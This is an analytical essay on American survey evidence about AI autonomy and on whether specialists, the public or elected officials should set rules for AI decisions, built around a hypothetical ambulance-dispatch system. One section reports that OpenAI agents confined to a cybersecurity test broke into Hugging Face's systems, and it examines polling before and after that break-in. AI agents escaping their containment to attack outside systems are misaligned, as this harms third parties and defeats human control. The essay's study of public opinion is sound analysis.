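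Even the public's average view is hard to track over time, because few surveys have repeated the same questions for long. Dreksler and colleagues think some German and British surveys come closest to doing so, but they also cite one long American comparison. In January 2023, 73% of US adults felt that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, almost the same share as in April 2015.

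Other averages have moved, though not steadily. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025), but almost all of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Comparing only the last two years would suggest a sharp turn against AI, even though the 2026 share was almost the same as in 2023.

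### The same people asked twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 members of a probability-based panel of US adults twice, first in February or March 2026 and again about four months later. The table shows the test-retest correlations from the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Question | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|
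| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the US over the next ten years | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

The correlation between the spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean that the spring answers didn't help predict the summer ones. The spring answers therefore account for about 41% of the variation in the summer answers (0.64 squared). Most people who were gloomy about AI in spring were still on the gloomy side in summer, but many had changed their answers.

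This movement doesn't show in the average. The share of the full sample that expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in spring and 39% in summer, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if opinions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that only about two-thirds of the spring pessimists were still pessimists in summer. A similar number of other people must have become pessimists in place of those who changed their minds.

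Not all of them had changed their minds. Someone torn between "somewhat negative" and the middle option might choose either on a given day. A third interview would help separate this noise from real change. If the instability were all noise, the first and third sets of answers would also correlate at about 0.64. If opinions were drifting steadily and people answered without noise, the correlation would fall to about 0.41.

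A correlation also can't show whether everyone moved in the same direction, because it would still be 1 if every answer shifted by the same amount. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in those four months, by far the largest change Annenberg tested. The figure for AI's expected impact leaves out about 150 panel members who didn't give a view both times, whose opinions were probably the least settled.

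None of these questions was about autonomy. Answers about whether a machine should decide parole might be less stable, because few people have thought about it, or more stable, if they rest on a firm belief that somebody should be answerable for the decision. A search found no study that asked the same people such a question twice.

### Two parties changed places

The National AI Opinion Monitor surveys new people each time, but it still shows large shifts within each party. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, Rutgers University reports. Confidence among all adults barely changed and stood at 46%.

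The Monitor didn't follow individuals, so some of the reversal could come from people who changed party but kept their view of AI. But 23 points is a lot to explain that way, and another poll suggests a similar shift. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and notes that the White House changed hands in between. If people's confidence in AI depends partly on who is in power, the parties could swap places again.

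The reversal doesn't extend to every attitude. In October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans put AI in the top two categories of risk to society, according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). In Gallup's survey, Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026. This was the largest drop of any political group, although Republicans were still the most trusting.

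Most Republicans still support regulating AI. In the Monitor, 57% of them wanted strict regulation, compared with 62% of Democrats. The gap was much wider in Annenberg's summer survey, where 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Answering that question also involves judging the government, which may be why the parties differ more on it.

### Whether use weakens refusal

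In the Rutgers survey, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. If familiarity made people more willing to let machines decide, the public's refusal should have started to weaken. Rutgers gives no earlier figures for its questions about who should decide on hiring, parole and other matters, so checking this requires other polls.

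The most useful survey question comes from Ipsos (2026), which polled US adults in July 2025 and again on July 28–29, 2026. It asked whether they would trust humans, AI or humans using AI to do each of 11 tasks. They could choose more than one answer.

| Task | Trust AI, 2025 | Trust AI, 2026 | Trust humans using AI, 2025 | Trust humans using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | 15% | 16% | 30% | 29% |
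| Read medical test results | 14% | 18% | 30% | 33% |
| Identify potential criminal activity | 20% | 16% | 38% | 36% |
| Control air traffic | 11% | 8% | 26% | 26% |
| Create advertising content | 24% | 31% | 37% | 37% |

Trust in AI rose by less than a point on average across the 11 tasks. Only the seven-point rise for advertising is clearly larger than chance would produce. Screening applicants isn't the same as choosing one, but the two are similar enough that this result is evidence against any rapid softening of views on hiring.

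Gallup's figures on performance fit this. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does about as well as people, not better. Opinion hardly changed on hiring recommendations. Pew's experts were as sceptical as the public about this task, so the public may have good reason not to change its mind.

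Still, these polls could miss a modest effect. Suppose 20% of AI users and 5% of non-users would trust AI to screen applicants, and that using AI causes the whole difference. A rise in use from 50% to 72% would then increase overall trust by 0.22 × 15, or about three points. That is roughly the margin of error for a change between two polls of a thousand people. Bad news about AI could also have cancelled out the effect of using it.

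People who use AI heavily think better of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. But 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many heavy users may have had little choice about using it, since 31% of employed adults in the Monitor said their job required it.

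AI use can also fall. The share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in spring to 16% in summer, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. School and university holidays may explain some of this. The Monitor's 72% is the share of people who have used a major tool, including those who tried one and gave up.

### What people hand over in practice

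Polls on delegation can lag behind what people do. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, and 16% said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the past six months. The survey also found that 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, 10% had used agents to buy products, and 9% had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, up from 5% the year before.

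EY, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, tells business leaders that the only question now is how quickly people will accept autonomous AI. Its figures need some caution. Self-driving taxis didn't operate in many of the countries it surveyed, so some of the 9% may have been thinking of a car that keeps itself in its lane. Respondents could similarly have mistaken a standing order at a bank for AI that manages money.

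Even at face value, the 16% doesn't contradict the polls on hiring and parole, because EY's respondents were delegating their own affairs and their willingness depended on the task. More than a third would prefer AI to automatically apply a discount at checkout, but only 14% would let it make investment decisions alone. Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential.

Software developers' behaviour is recorded as they work, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it takes certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and that several plans now start in a mode in which the agent works without step-by-step approval.

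A 97% approval rate could mean users have stopped reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Anthropic thinks most are probably routine but that review can become a habit. If it does, the eight in ten Global Dialogues participants who wanted agents to ask first might soon stop paying attention too.

More experienced users seem to delegate more. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But people who distrust the tool may abandon it early, and the product also improved over the same period.

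The new default will make these records harder to interpret. Many people keep whatever setting they are given, so a developer who lets the agent work unsupervised may not have chosen to. Developers can also usually test code and undo a bad change, but an extra year in prison can't be undone. Developers' habits are therefore weak evidence of what they would accept from a machine in a parole hearing.

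### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An event like this might make people less willing to let machines act alone. Measuring that change requires asking the same question before and after the event, which few pollsters have done.

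The best-matched polls from before and after the break-in are Quinnipiac's. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and in September 53% did. If the break-in changed this opinion, the change had disappeared or been offset within about two months.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll seems to show the opposite, but its rise from August to September is within the margin of error, and the August poll was already after the break-in. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of respondents in September said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March.

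Views on AI's ethics and speed seem to have changed just as little. In an Economist/YouGov poll at the start of June, about three-quarters of Americans doubted AI's ability to make ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*). In late July, 73% told YouGov (2026) that they didn't trust AI to make such decisions, though the wording may have differed and some respondents may not have heard about the break-in yet.

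In Pew's February survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). YouGov found 63% in July, and the AP-NORC survey found 64% in late September, as Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The three pollsters worded the question differently, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it makes a large and lasting rise in that share over these months unlikely.

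Concern about AI may have spiked briefly. On August 4, Opinion Today's *Topline* (2026) listed an article headlined "Concern about AI spikes following OpenAI hacking incident", but a search didn't find the poll behind it.

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the break-in, because by late September an Anthropic researcher had also resigned over the danger to humanity, and 69% of Reuters' respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight. The break-in was also about agents escaping human control, which may have little bearing on whether a bank's software should approve loans. Annenberg finished its second round of interviews on July 19. If it interviewed the same people again, it could at least compare how views had changed since then among those who had heard about the break-in and those who hadn't.

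### How well each difference has held up

The table ranks the main differences by how strong the evidence is that they last. A difference can be well established at one date but untested over time.

| Difference | Over time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The public trusts humans using AI more than AI alone | Well supported | True of all 11 Ipsos tasks in both 2025 and 2026 |
| The public trusts AI less to screen job applicants than to create advertising | Well supported | Same order in both years, with a wider difference in 2026 |
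| Researchers see more benefit in AI than the public does | Uncertain | Several comparisons using data from 2020 to 2024 agree, but none repeated the same questions with both groups |
| Democrats and Republicans differ in their confidence in AI | Uncertain | A gap at both dates, but in opposite directions |
| Researchers are more likely than the public to expect to trust AI with important decisions | Untested | One paired survey, in 2024 |
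| Officials or military officers differ from the public on who should have the final say | Untested | No repeated comparison |

Two years of evidence is not much for calling these differences "well supported", and both are differences within the public. There is even less evidence on officials. American local officials became more supportive of regulation between 2022 and 2023, but nobody asked them and the public the same question in both years.

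It is hardest to tell whether researchers' greater optimism will last. It has appeared in surveys with different samples and questions, so it is probably not a quirk of one year. But the researchers answered no later than 2024, and the public has since become more worried, at least about work. In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The gap on jobs has probably widened if researchers still think as they did in 2024, but it may have narrowed if AI agents have alarmed them too.

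## The case for specialists, the public or officials setting the rules

We can't work out which group the law should follow from the fact that the public and AI researchers disagree, even if they go on disagreeing for decades. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone who gets parole. To conclude that the law should forbid this, we also need a reason why a majority's preference should bind everyone else. Arguments based on what specialists or elected officials think similarly need a reason why those groups should have authority.

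Suppose a regional ambulance service could let an AI system rank emergency calls by urgency, with no dispatcher checking the ranking. About 2,000 people in the region have heart attacks each year. Dispatchers mistake about 100 of these heart attacks (5%) for minor complaints, and the system would mistake about 40 (2%). In a poll, 75% of residents want a dispatcher to decide.

### From a majority preference to a rule

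The simplest argument from the poll has two premises:

1. Most residents prefer that a dispatcher decide.
2. Whenever most people prefer a rule, the authorities should adopt it.

If most people want a dispatcher to decide where ambulances go, and the authorities should do what most people want, then a dispatcher should decide. A survey can establish the first premise, but the second is a moral claim, and it is false because a majority might prefer to send ambulances to its own neighbourhoods first. Anyone who relies on the poll needs a weaker premise, such as that the authorities should follow a majority that is well informed, reached its view through a fair process and wants nothing that violates other people's rights. The poll supports leaving the decision to a dispatcher only if all those conditions hold.

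The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, explains why preferences have little authority by themselves. He asks which values AI systems should follow, but most of his reasons also apply to polls. People sometimes want things that harm them, often because they don't know the consequences. They also have preferences about how others should live, and counting those automatically would restrict other people's freedom. And people adapt to bad treatment. A job applicant rejected fifty times by software may stop objecting, even though the software is no fairer than before.

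There may also be no majority view to follow. Gabriel cites research, dating back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, on the difficulty of combining individual rankings into a collective one. Suppose the residents divide into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary of machines | Dispatcher alone | Dispatcher advised by AI | AI alone |
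| Want accuracy with a check | Dispatcher advised by AI | AI alone | Dispatcher alone |
| Want one clear decider | AI alone | Dispatcher alone | Dispatcher advised by AI |

Two-thirds prefer a dispatcher alone to a dispatcher advised by AI, two-thirds prefer a dispatcher advised by AI to AI alone, and two-thirds prefer AI alone to a dispatcher alone. Whichever option the service picks, a majority would prefer another. A pollster who offered only two of the options would always find a clear majority, but the winner would depend on which two were offered.

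Gabriel thinks that when people vote for a principle, they actively endorse it, which can make it binding in a way that their preferences alone wouldn't. Each vote also counts equally. Poll answers can inform whoever makes the rule, but they don't authorise anyone to make it, because respondents have agreed only to answer questions.

### Specialists and the cost of mistaken fears

The case for specialists assumes that rules should prevent as much harm as possible. Its supporters argue that specialists know best which rules would do that, and that other people misjudge risks in ways that lead to worse rules. In the example, requiring a dispatcher would delay ambulances for 60 more heart attack patients a year, some of whom would probably die.

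The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this case about risk in general, mostly with pollution and similar hazards in mind. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concludes that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead of ordinary people. Sunstein (2002), in the *Yale Law Journal*, drew on psychological research which found that people care relatively little about differences in probability once a risk stirs their emotions. A resident who has just read of a death caused by an AI ranking may find a 2% error rate as frightening as a 5% one.

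Sunstein (2006) argues in *Misfearing* that people sometimes fear things that are not very dangerous, but also sometimes neglect serious risks. Letting specialists set the rules would therefore not necessarily mean more automation. Some of the Americans who act on AI answers without checking them might be safer under stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

Sunstein proposed giving expert agencies insulated from politics as much power over risk as possible, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), an account by one of his critics. The staff of such agencies are officials as well as specialists, and few would be AI researchers. This matters because somebody who designs AI models may know little about heart attacks, and the system's error rate depends on the callers, the phone lines and how local people describe chest pain. Only people who have measured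 the error rate where the system will run know what it is.

Showing that the public is wrong is also not enough to make the case for specialists. *Risk and Reason*, a critical review of one of Sunstein's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says he must also show that the experts are right. The claim that specialists know the error rates is unproven until somebody tests it. The ambulance service could do so by running the system silently alongside its dispatchers for a year and comparing both rankings with what the hospitals found.

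Money is another problem, since many of the people who know a system best work for the company that sells it. In an interview for Pew's 2024 study, an expert at a private company told McClain and colleagues that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but that this doesn't necessarily have much influence on what they pursue or how quickly they release it. AI specialists may also overlook people unlike themselves. In the study's survey, 75% of experts thought the people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said the same of women's views and 26% of Black adults' views.

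An agency choosing specialists can exclude anyone who owns shares in the manufacturer and recruit more widely, but it can't so easily fix the narrowness of their expertise. A statistician can establish that the system makes 60 fewer mistakes, but she has no special knowledge of whether that is worth losing a dispatcher who can be questioned afterwards. That is a judgment about values, and residents are entitled to make it too. The case for letting specialists measure the errors is much stronger than the case for letting them set the rule.

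### Whether competence gives a right to decide

Some philosophers think specialists would lack the right to set the rule even if they understood everything relevant to it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what the holders of any power over people use it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Preventing 60 mistakes is an answer to the first question. It doesn't show that the service follows published rules, treats similar callers alike or lets people challenge a decision. It also doesn't show that whoever chose the system had the right to choose it.

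Lazar thinks that when power amounts to governing, the right to exercise it must come from the people it governs, through democratic procedures. Otherwise some people stand above others, and the community no longer controls the terms on which it lives. He argues that we have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator.

His example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. In the past, nobody could influence these decisions across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could now do so by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. The new definition might be better than the old one, but no voter or legislator would have helped choose it.

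Lazar cites Richard Arneson as a defender of the opposing view, that using power well is enough to give someone a right to it. On this view, democracy is valuable because it tends to produce good decisions, and specialists should decide instead if they reliably made better ones. Lazar concedes that a good enough end could make unauthorised power permissible overall, though he thinks something objectionable would remain. This concession is significant because preventing deaths is about as good an end as a rule can have.

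Lazar also considers the objection that most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has three features that government often lacks: trials can measure how well a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

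By these standards, specialists have a better claim to set the rules for ambulance calls than for parole. Hospitals soon find out who had a heart attack, and both the ambulance service and the patient want the ambulance to arrive in time. But the specialists' weaker claim over parole doesn't by itself strengthen anyone else's, since legislators and voters also don't know what a prisoner who was denied parole would have done if released.

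### What the public's judgments of risk include

The case for letting the public set the rules begins with the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Most people AI systems judge are members of the public. In 2024, 59% of US adults told McClain and colleagues that they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and only 14% felt they had a lot. Among AI experts, the figures were 46% and 23%.

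Another premise, from the psychologist Paul Slovic, is that the public's judgments of risk contain information that experts' judgments leave out. In research summarised in his *Perception of Risk* (1987), members of an American civic group ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgments closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. Lay people could estimate deaths fairly well when asked to, but their judgments of risk also reflected other concerns, including whether people chose to face a hazard, whether they could control it, and whether those exposed to its dangers also received its benefits.

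The ambulance example shows why fairness might matter. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 heart attack patients speak little English, and dispatchers make mistakes equally often with everyone, but the AI system makes more mistakes with accented speech.

| Patients | Dispatchers' mistakes | AI system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 who speak English well | 90 | 10 |
| 200 who speak little English | 10 | 30 |
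| All 2,000 | 100 | 40 |

The system makes 60 fewer mistakes overall but three times as many with people who speak little English. A specialist who reports only the totals will recommend it. A resident may understand the totals and still think it wrong to make most people safer by putting a few at greater risk, and counting heart attacks cannot prove her mistaken.

Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues criticize Sunstein more broadly in *Fear of Democracy*. They argue that people see risks in ways that fit their picture of a good society, and that this explains public conflict and expert disagreement over risk better than faulty reasoning does. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) conclude that anyone genuinely committed to democracy must not simply dismiss popular fears as errors.

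Sunstein replied that culture has this influence because people's ability to reason about risk is limited. He is right about some cases, such as when somebody's politics lead her to believe, falsely, that the system makes more mistakes than dispatchers do. But wanting mistakes to fall evenly is a value, not a false belief. Sunstein's reply is also a problem for his own proposal, because experts have politics too.

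His critics Braman and co-authors suggest a better defence of his position in *Fear of Democracy*. Leaving risk to expert calculation, they say, may protect the law from a divisive contest over whose picture of society it should endorse. Residents who disagree about immigration or the proper size of government might still agree to count heart attacks. But somebody must decide whether to count them separately for people who speak little English, and that decision could reopen the argument.

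The case for the public also has weaknesses, the first of which is that many people pay little attention to AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in February 2026 only 48% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI, and another 48% had heard a little. People may not even notice the systems that affect them. In the 2024 survey, 79% of experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public thought they did. A patient can hardly consent to a ranking system she has never heard of. Her unfamiliarity with it is a reason to tell her about it, and to give citizens time to study a question before asking them to decide it, but it also makes her present opinion a weak basis for a rule.

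The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create moral blind spots. He may well be right about resources and injustice, since the residents with time for a consultation on ambulance software are unlikely to be typical of those who need ambulances. But he objects only to adding broad public participation, so an elected council could still make the decision.

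Majorities can also override minorities. Few voters expect ever to face a parole board, so they might accept a harsh system they would never tolerate for themselves. If people should have a say because they bear the risk, then prisoners and the people they might harm after release have a stronger claim than the average respondent to a national poll. In the ambulance example, the 200 patients who speak little English have the strongest complaint, but they would make up at most a tenth of any vote among patients.

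One reply is to let majorities decide only within limits set by human rights, which Gabriel thinks people with very different beliefs can support. Another is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, a thought experiment he takes from John Rawls. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would want opportunities for human control because they would value their autonomy. That seems plausible for parole but is less clear for ambulance calls, where somebody who didn't know whether she spoke English might still prefer a 2% chance of a mistake to the dispatchers' 5%. She would choose the dispatchers if she cared most about the worst position she could end up in.

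### Officials who can bind a company

Officials can stop a company from selling a dangerous product because they make and enforce the law, a power that AI researchers and poll respondents don't have. Officials also have to weigh interests that the other two groups can ignore. For example, the ambulance service could spend the money for the ranking system on more ambulances or interpreters instead. Voters can remove elected officials who choose badly, but they can't remove the head of the manufacturer.

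On Lazar's account, elected officials have the best claim of the three groups to set the rules, because the people they govern have authorised them. He thinks governments that use AI should be able to produce an audit trail from a decision to the person who made it, and from that person back to the voters. Officials can break this trail by handing their work to companies. Governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to digital platforms, which usually escape liability if they promptly remove pirated material. The platforms remove too much because that is safer for them, and Lazar thinks this amounts to rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

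Elections are a crude way to control the use of AI, because people vote on many issues at once and can't directly remove the civil servant who buys the software. Between elections, officials may come to serve the industry they regulate, a problem known as capture. They depend on companies in the industry for information, and some may hope to work there later. Officials who understand little about AI are probably easier to capture. A university expert interviewed by McClain and colleagues thought that members of Congress at hearings on AI "don't understand it at all", but considered regulation very important.

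Officials also have their own reasons to automate, because they run large organisations on limited budgets. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to thousands of people after calculating that they had been overpaid benefits. It did this by averaging their income. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed. Lazar notes that the errors disproportionately affected the people least able to cope with them.

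Elected ministers stood behind Robodebt, so a mandate from voters doesn't guarantee fair treatment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that agencies that automate in ways that weaken explanations, record-keeping and appeals risk errors and also undermine the state's right to govern through law. An official who wants to set rules for lenders' AI systems is in a weak position if her own department can't explain its decisions.

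But Robodebt also shows that people can challenge a government in court. A class action exposed the averaging rule, and the courts could hold the government to its own laws. People can sue companies too, but usually only for breaking rules that legislators or judges have made. Officials' failures are therefore a good reason to limit officials through courts, appeals and published reasons, but a weaker reason to replace them with specialists or companies, who would need the same limits and would be harder to remove.

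### Confidence in government and companies

Surveys are the most direct evidence of whether people trust the institutions that make rules. In 2024, McClain and colleagues asked the public and AI experts how confident they were that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked the public the same questions in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence. The party figures include independents who lean towards a party.

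| Group | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 53% | No survey | 55% | No survey |
| Public | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

Experts were slightly less distrustful than the public in 2024, by nine points for the government and four for companies. The public was also more often unsure, and among people who gave a definite view, the gaps were about 13 and nine points. Only 7% of the public and 13% of experts had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, while 8% of the public and 16% of experts had that much confidence in companies.

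Similarly, in a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.

Many people distrust both the government and companies, so distrust of the government shouldn't be read as support for letting companies set the rules. In 2026, 67% lacked confidence in the government and 59% in companies, which means at least 26% (67 + 59 − 100) and at most 59% lacked confidence in both. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of both institutions rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, so neither group shifted its trust from one to the other.

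People can also lack confidence in a regulator because they want a stronger one. Most of the public worried more about too little regulation of AI than about too much, so a lack of confidence in regulators doesn't necessarily mean people want companies to regulate themselves. Yet if officials do nothing, companies will make many of the decisions by default. Lazar's later lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that companies already settle questions of safety on their own, without transparency or proper authority.

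Low confidence in the government is also a weak argument for letting specialists set the rules. Pew didn't ask either group how much confidence they would have in AI researchers as rule-makers, so these figures don't show whether they would trust researchers more. As with confidence in AI itself, the shifts within each party may also reflect who is in power, and people can dislike those in office without wanting the government to have less power.

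Californians seem to want several groups involved. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 adults in the state in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77% wanted the government to require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety, 72% thought that organisations investing in AI should help to establish guidelines, and 67% agreed that making AI safe needs a joint effort by civil society, industry, government and universities.

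Yet 59% of the same respondents didn't trust companies to protect their personal data. These answers are compatible, because a resident can want the manufacturer of the ranking system to explain how it works but not to decide how the service uses it. Respondents also distinguished between the government regulating AI and using it. Only 12% thought federal agencies should use AI for decisions that directly affect them and their community, and 65% thought they shouldn't.

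The survey doesn't show who should have the last word when these groups disagree. Respondents could agree that everyone should take part without having to choose between the groups, which is partly why "a joint effort" sounds attractive.

### The premises that surveys can test

The arguments for letting each group set the rules mix claims about how people behave with claims about who has a right to decide. Surveys can help test many of the claims about behavior, but some also need other evidence.

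| Premise | Can a survey test it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists know error rates better than other people do | Partly | Ask each group for estimates, then compare these with records |
| Fear makes people neglect probability | Yes | Randomly vary the probability and how vividly the question describes the harm |
| Lay people care about consent, control and fairness | Yes | Vary these while keeping the number of deaths the same |
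| Officials weigh competing interests fairly | Hardly | Study their decisions and who lobbied them |
| People who bear a risk should have a say in it | No | Moral argument |
| Competence gives a right to decide | No | Moral argument |

Some of the factual premises may hold for one use of AI but not for another. In the experiment on drone strikes, a small difference in risk changed most people's preference, which suggests that many people respond to error rates. This is evidence against the idea that fear always makes people ignore probability, at least when the risks are stated clearly and the danger is to strangers.

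Surveying people about who should set the rules would not settle the moral premises. If 70% answered "specialists", we could conclude that specialists should set the rules only by assuming that a majority has the authority to choose the rule-makers, which is part of what the argument is about. The reasoning would be just as circular if 70% answered "the public".

Such a survey would still measure whether people recognise an institution's authority. This matters even if they are wrong about its right to rule, because a rule that most people reject will be hard to enforce. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats this recognition as depending on whether decisions appear to have reasons, an identifiable author and somebody who will answer for them.

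Questions about confidence measure this recognition poorly because they are about whether an institution will do its job well. It would be better to ask people whether they would accept a decision they disliked. The ambulance service could ask the 75% of residents who want a dispatcher whether they would accept the AI system if the elected council approved it after a public hearing. It could ask other residents the same question with a panel of doctors, or the manufacturer, in place of the council.

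## Ways to set rules while the groups disagree

Employers and courts already use AI, so somebody has to make rules for it before researchers, officials and the public agree. The same opinions can lead to a ban, a requirement that a person decide, or no rule at all, depending on the procedure used to make the rules.

### What one survey would decide

The answers in the National AI Opinion Monitor have a natural order: no use, assistance only, AI decides. If all the respondents stood in a line in that order, the one in the middle would be the median respondent. Her choice would beat each of the others in a majority vote, as long as nobody ranks the middle option last. (The votes on the ambulance service went round in a circle because a third of residents ranked a dispatcher advised by AI last.)

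The table combines the shares that Rutgers University reports for assistance with assumed figures for the other answers. The assumed figures fit the published ranges across all five decisions, which are 45% to 54% for no use and under 10% for AI deciding. They also fit the 7% to 9% for AI deciding that Rutgers found in the Monitor's New Jersey sample.

| Answer | Hiring | Parole |
|---|---|---|
| No use (assumed) | 46% | 54% |
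| Assistance only | 34% | 26% |
| AI decides (assumed) | 8% | 8% |
| Unsure or no answer (assumed) | 12% | 12% |

Among people with a view, 52% want no AI in hiring and 61% want none in parole decisions, so the median respondent chooses "no use" for both. This result doesn't depend on the assumed figures, because even for hiring, at least 45% wanted no use and fewer than 44% accepted any. But the majority on hiring could be as small as 51%, and an opt-in sample could easily be off by more than one percentage point.

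If 54% of all respondents want no AI used in parole decisions, the median stays at "no use" whichever way the unsure lean. For hiring, the median would move to "assistance only" if more than two-thirds of the unsure leaned towards accepting some AI. A pollster could ask them which way they lean.

Suppose a ban needs two-thirds of the votes. The ban fails for both hiring and parole, so AI stays legal in both. If AI were already illegal and its supporters needed two-thirds to allow it, they would fail too. The two-thirds requirement therefore favours the existing law.

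A rule that a person must have the final say would get much more support. If the people who want no AI would prefer AI that assists to AI that decides, 91% of those with a view would support the rule. Support would still be 79% for hiring and 71% for parole even if we used the lowest published share for "no use" and counted every unsure person as an opponent.

| Procedure | Hiring | Parole |
|---|---|---|
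| Majority of people with a view | No use | No use |
| Majority, if all the unsure accept assistance | Assistance only | No use |
| Two-thirds needed for a ban | No ban | No ban |
| Two-thirds needed to give a person the final say | Passes | Passes |
| Individual right to opt out | Each applicant chooses | Each prisoner chooses |

An individual right to opt out of AI in hiring would let each applicant choose. If people acted on their views, about 46% of applicants would refuse AI. Fewer probably would in practice, since many people keep the default. People who want no AI in hiring may also object to how it treats others, and opting out wouldn't change that.

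### Asking people after they have heard the evidence

Most of the Monitor's respondents had probably spent little time thinking about AI and parole. In citizens' deliberation, by contrast, a representative sample hears evidence and discusses it before answering. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes one version, Deliberative Polling, which surveys participants before and after small-group discussions and expert panels. Comparing the two surveys shows how opinions changed.

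Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in November 2025 to ask 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. It worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

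Neither summary gives the share of participants who held each view before and after the discussions, so they don't show that deliberation made people more open to agents. In the Global Dialogues survey, which informed the forum, the Collective Intelligence Project had already found that around eight in ten people preferred agents that ask first. Many of Stanford's participants may therefore have held the same view before the discussions as they did afterward.

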